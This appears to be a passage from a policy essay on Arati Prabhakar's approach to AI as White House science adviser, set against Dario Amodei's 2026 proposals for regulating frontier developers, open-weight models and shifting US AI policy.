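Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He also argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company is willing, or required, to hold it back.

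Developers make most of these choices before the public can use the model, so laws about use come too late to influence them. Those laws may also fail to cover harm that happens inside the company, for example if a model goes wrong while helping to build its successor.

Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

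He and Prabhakar largely agree about the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months earlier, he warned that commercial incentives could lead to a race to the bottom, although he also thinks companies can compete to be safer. He concludes that the law should impose duties on developers. Prabhakar also called for regulation, but never described developers' obligations in as much detail.

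Prabhakar's objections to controlling models are weaker against Amodei's plan than against a ban. Weights are hard to control once people have copied them, but Amodei wants the government to act while they are still on the company's computers. A delay of two or three months might hold up some useful research, but biologists could still use the model after it passed its tests. Testing is the more serious problem, because if red teaming is still as inadequate as she said it was in 2024, officials will often not know when to use their power to block training.

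Others think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and that liability alone is not enough because companies' incentives do not match the public's. This counts against relying only on existing law. But he treats deepfakes and child safety as ordinary regulatory questions, separate from the control of frontier models. The government can regulate both uses and models, as the 2023 executive order did to a small extent.

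### The case for fewer rules

Patel also put the opposite argument to Prabhakar. He said AI companies presented themselves as national champions that had to beat China and should not have to worry about compliance costs or safety. She replied that this was not really what she heard from them and that, "astonishingly," the industry spent a lot of time asking for regulation. That was true of some leading companies, but her reply did not address whether regulation would help China catch up.

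In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying that it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. President Trump revoked the order and three days later signed his own, in which he described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for systems free from ideological bias.

The best argument for this position is that early rules are based on guesses. Big companies can afford to comply with a bad rule, while small ones may give up and Chinese ones can ignore it. The compute threshold is some evidence for this, since a number that seemed sensible in 2023 was a poor guide three years later. But it is hard to show that the threshold slowed anyone down. Eight months after Biden signed the order, Prabhakar knew of no model that had reached the threshold, and a company whose model did reach it would only have had to report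 it.

Opponents of regulation also distrust the companies that ask for it. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller rivals found hard to meet. That is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's plan, but it doesn't affect whether the dangers are real.

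### Open weights and new promises

Open-weight models have become a hard problem for anyone who wants to control AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score as each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, put the gap at about four months. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap with their best internal models is probably larger.

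A gap this small supports Prabhakar's doubts. If the US government restricted only closed American models, anyone might be able to download a similar open model within a few months. But nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so tests before release matter even more for open models. American law cannot make a Chinese company run those tests, which helps explain why Amodei also wants an agreement with China. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

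The White House has returned to voluntary commitments for the leading American companies. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September 2026. According to Amodei, the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's earlier commitment, made on its own, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

Evaluators with that access could make promises easier to check than many from 2023, but the accord lacks the force of law. Companies sometimes hold back on their own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on one such case in November. But Anthropic's rivals did not have to wait, which is the kind of market pressure Prabhakar had described to the Associated Press three years earlier.

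## How her emphasis changed after ChatGPT

In 2023 Prabhakar talked mostly about managing AI's risks, and by the summer of 2024 she was hosting a conference about its benefits. She may have changed her mind, or she may just have reached the second half of a job she had always described the same way.

### Before ChatGPT

Her earlier record is of little help in tracing this change. Some time after she founded Actuate in 2019, she discussed data privacy, autonomous weapons and the state of American research with the journalist John Markoff in *Tech Innovation Needs Social Science*, an episode of the podcast *Human Centered*. In the White House, she regularly discussed privacy and research funding, but brought up autonomous weapons much less often.

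A Senate committee held Prabhakar's confirmation hearing on 20 July 2022, according to Harvey, four months before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT came out so soon after she took office that any comparison has to start in the spring of 2023.

### Urgency, then explanation

Prabhakar was already arguing for public uses of AI in her speech at Biden's Summit for Democracy on 30 March 2023. According to the American Institute of Physics, she complained that "deep-pocketed companies" were driving the most advanced research. "We need AI to do much more than just serve business interests," she said. She also announced a federal resource centre for trustworthy AI and said the administration wanted to create a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing power and data.

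At the Milken Institute a month later, she put more weight on risk. MeriTalk quoted her as calling AI "an intense area of focus" and saying that "to seize its benefits we have to start by managing its risks". She urged agencies and companies to use the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* while the White House worked on a broader policy.

Three days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft came to a meeting her office had initiated. Vice President Harris chaired it and Biden dropped in. Prabhakar told Issues in Science and Technology that Harris had reminded the companies of their moral as well as legal obligation to make products safe before releasing them. The voluntary commitments grew out of this meeting. She said her office had drawn the White House's attention to AI and then supplied "technical ground truth", meaning it explained to colleagues what the technology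 could and couldn't do.

That July, she argued that safeguards would help the industry. In Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023), she compared good regulation to the brakes on a car, which let a driver go faster. She said people would not get AI's full benefits until they trusted it. Fortune's *Insight from the UAE's minister for A.I.* (2023), a podcast that replayed the July interview in December, has a longer transcript. In it, she also said that, as a company executive, she had wanted clear regulations but not ones that "change and twitch as fast as the technology moves".

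Brakes are a good comparison for rules that attract customers by making a product safer. But some rules only add delay, and Prabhakar didn't explain how to distinguish the two kinds, beyond saying there was no fundamental trade-off "if you get regulation right".

After Biden signed the 2023 executive order, Prabhakar spent much of her time explaining it. On a FedScoop podcast, *An interview with the head of OSTP*, she discussed the order and the government's plans to hire AI staff. In December she called the order "the first broad cohesive action taken anywhere in the world" on AI. Sternlicht, who reported the remark, pointed out that the European Union had just released its own AI Act. Prabhakar later told Hendrix that the order had helped in talks with the Europeans and had left their act "somewhat more harmonized" with American policy than it would have been, but she didn't say which parts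 had changed.

### The AI Aspirations speech

By the spring of 2024, Prabhakar was describing the work on AI risk as a first stage. In *5 questions for Arati Prabhakar*, an interview for Politico's Digital Future Daily newsletter, Robertson (2024) asked her what government could be doing about technology that it wasn't. "Right now, it is time to go big with AI," she answered. She listed what the administration had done about risk, including a United Nations resolution on AI that the United States proposed and 122 countries co-sponsored, and said it was time to write "the next chapter". She said her office was "cooking up some work on that".

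The result was AI Aspirations, a conference in Washington on 13 June 2024. In her opening speech, which the White House published as prepared, Prabhakar said the reason to manage AI's risks was to use it for the country's great ambitions. She compared the safeguards to a stable platform for people to stand on "to reach for the stars". Companies were already using AI to serve consumers and one another, and she wanted to know what it could do for public missions. Seven officials each presented one answer, and the White House listed all seven afterwards.

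| Field | Presenter's organisation | What AI might make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | ARPA-H, a health research agency | Drugs for seemingly intractable diseases in months rather than decades |
| Education | National Center for Special Education Research | Individualised learning that helps every teacher help every student |
| Weather | NOAA, the weather and oceans agency | Forecasts for single neighbourhoods, further ahead |
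| Electricity | ARPA-E, an energy research agency | Flexible, reliable grids that speed up the spread of clean energy |
| Materials | OSTP | Sustainable new materials for chip-making in years rather than decades |
| Transport | Department of Transportation | Projects in every region that save lives |
| Government services | Office of Management and Budget | Services that reach people when they need them and protect their privacy |

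Prabhakar stressed that chatbots would do only a little of this. She said some of the projects would build on language models, but almost all needed their own models. A model for drug discovery would learn from molecular and medical data, one for weather from barometric readings and radar, and one for the grid from voltages and currents. She may have slightly overstated the point, because education and government services depend heavily on explaining things in words, which is what language models do best.

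She also warned that nobody could just show data to a model and "watch the magic happen". Companies often kept the necessary data to themselves, or nobody had collected it yet. After training a model, researchers had to test it in the real world and then persuade people to use it. She argued that industry could not do all this alone because much of the research was too far from any product, some models needed data from several companies, and a public mission was different from a market opportunity.

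Each of the seven presenters also had to say what could go wrong in their field, and a panel of experts discussed the same question. Hendrix reported that several speakers brought up the failure to regulate social media. Senator Mark Warner described proposals for drones that Ukraine could launch in swarms, with no human in contact with them afterwards.

The goals were vague by Prabhakar's own standards. She admired Biden's Cancer Moonshot for its target of halving the death rate by 2047, and told Issues in Science and Technology that a goal like that forces people to ask, "What would it take to get there?" But she set no deadlines or budgets in her speech at AI Aspirations. It would be hard to say when the government had achieved "safer transportation infrastructure". The administration also had only seven months left to start.

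### AI inside government

The government's own use of AI fell well short of these ambitions. When Levy asked about it in the spring of 2024, Prabhakar said agencies were using it in "more modest ways". The Department of Veterans Affairs was using it to learn from veterans' feedback, and the Social Security Administration was using it to process disability claims faster. Levy objected that these were older programmes and asked whether AI would start drafting documents for officials. Prabhakar thought it could, once agencies had worked out how to avoid leaking sensitive data or building in bias.

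By then the White House budget office had finished its AI rules for agencies. Harvey reported that from March 2024 agencies had to manage the risks of the AI they used, disclose how they used it and appoint chief AI officers.

Agencies also needed people who understood the technology. The 2023 executive order called for a "talent surge", and Prabhakar told Hendrix she was particularly passionate about this part because she had spent half her career in government and half in the private sector. The government advertised on AI.gov for people with all kinds of backgrounds. In the spring, she told Levy that officials were still matching applicants to jobs. By June, she told Hendrix, they had received "a huge number of really exciting resumes" and some recruits from technology companies had started work, though she did not say how many. She called the hiring drive "a project without end".

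### Research money and China

In 2024 she often argued that the government was spending too little on research. She told The Verge that by 2021 the United States was spending about $800 billion a year on research and development, the overwhelming share of it from industry. She was happy about this, and when Levy asked if the shift from public to private money worried her, she said, "It's not a competition!" But companies have little reason to pay for basic research whose results anyone can use, and meeting some public needs will never be profitable.

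Her main request was for the National AI Research Resource. It was running as a pilot with $30 million, and FedScoop reported that she wanted Congress to approve $2.6 billion over six years. She called even that "just table stakes" because it would cover only computing and data, and the country also needed basic research across many areas of AI. At a Politico conference, according to MeriTalk, she asked for billions so that AI development would not come to depend on the biggest technology companies.

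Levy rightly objected that the sum was tiny beside what a company like OpenAI was receiving. It comes to about $430 million a year for the whole country's researchers, when a single leading model could already cost $100 million or more to train in 2023. So the plan could not have put universities level with the leading companies. It made more sense for the specialised scientific models she described at AI Aspirations, many of which need far less computing. Congress did not authorise the money before she left office.

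Prabhakar told both Hendrix and The Verge that federal research spending had grown in Biden's first budgets, but that Republican spending caps had then forced a significant cut. She told Hendrix that China had announced a 10% increase in its own research spending the same week as the cut. She called the moment a "jump ball", the basketball term for a ball that either side can win.

This was a partisan account, since Biden had signed the caps into law in 2023 as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit. The comparison with China also shows only which way each country's spending was moving, not which spent more. Still, it was awkward for an administration that talked so much about leading the world in AI to be cutting the research behind it. FedScoop noted that, in a call with reporters, she named the national laboratories among the institutions whose funding worried her. She discussed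 the subject again that October, in the interview covered by Washington AI Network's *Arati Prabhakar, chief White House science advisor, calls for more federal investment* (2024).

China had been part of her case for much longer. In her July 2023 interview with Fortune, she said that nobody wanted a future shaped by the technology of authoritarian regimes. In a speech at Carnegie that November, she said that "American leadership in the world today requires American leadership in AI," and went on to say that leadership meant getting AI right at home and working with allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). She repeated the quoted sentence almost word for word at AI Aspirations, but there she used it to argue for more research.

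### As the policy came undone

Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal the 2023 executive order, won the presidential election in November 2024. Two weeks later Prabhakar gave a talk at MIT, much of it about cancer and climate change. On AI, she called for "active steps" towards a future in which it "allows people to do more and earn more", according to MIT News' *A vision for U.S. science success*. She also said the United States should always keep its strength in basic research.

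At George Washington University the following January, she began with the dangers. She described a future in which companies track every click, fraud destroys trust, governments pry into private lives, and people build discrimination into housing, lending and health care. According to GW Today, she then listed protections the administration had put in place. Banks that used algorithms to assess loans had to explain why they turned someone down, health care providers had to make sure diagnostic AI did not discriminate, and a new federal rule made it illegal to use AI to impersonate a business or government agency for fraud. She turned to new drugs, education and weather forecasts only after this.

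Since leaving office she has spoken mainly about research cuts. In October 2025 she told an audience at Harvard that the country was "in the middle of an assault on the public investment in research". *Former White House science advisor warns of lasting damage from Trump-era research* (Hughes, 2025) includes an example she gave from her own career. A chemicals manufacturer she once worked for did no research into how its materials affected people's health, because it counted on the government to do it. In November she thanked the Brennan Center, a legal institute, in a Bluesky post for drawing attention to a brief she had submitted to a court about the freeze on federal research funding.

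She also criticised the new administration's approach to AI that November, when Trump said he would stop states from regulating it. Fast Company's *'Huge red flag'* mentions "the authoritarian moment" in its headline, but the remarks it quotes are about the lack of federal regulation. Prabhakar said the federal government had not taken even minimal steps to protect children from AI, despite broad support in both parties. She said it "just makes no sense whatsoever" to tell states to leave the matter to Washington and then oppose every measure there.

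### A change of mind or a change of task

Prabhakar's emphasis arguably shifted from the risks of AI to its benefits. At Milken in 2023, she said that the government had to "start" with the risks. A year later, she told Hendrix that she wanted it to pursue the opportunities "equally aggressively". She also introduced AI Aspirations, a day-long event in Washington on the benefits, which she called "the other side of the equation". She had not held such an event in 2023.

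But she had argued for public uses of AI in March 2023, before the voluntary commitments or the executive order. In her testimony to the House subcommittee that September, she covered both risks and benefits and made the case for American leadership. Her later statements also closely fit the policy calendar. She stressed risk while the White House was negotiating with companies and drafting the order, then turned to benefits once agencies were carrying it out. In January 2025, when Trump was about to revoke the order, she opened with the dangers again, which she would have had little reason to do if she had simply grown more optimistic about AI.

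Her Harvard talk is the best evidence that she believed the formula, because by then she no longer worked for Biden and nobody was requiring her to repeat it. She still said that the aim was to "get all the benefits while minimizing the risks", and again gave faster drug development, better education and more accurate weather forecasts as examples. She may, however, have been repeating a familiar line or defending her record.

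The formula would fit almost any policy, even that of an official who worked only on safety or only on promoting AI. Her work is therefore a better guide to her emphasis than her summary of it, and in 2024 she worked on both safety and promoting AI. Three weeks before AI Aspirations, she and Jennifer Klein asked companies to help stop the spread of sexual deepfakes.

Deepfakes are also where she most clearly learned something. In 2023 she listed many possible harms, but by the middle of 2024 she was calling deepfakes a "today problem". She became more definite about the harm AI was doing in the same months that she was making her most hopeful speeches about it.
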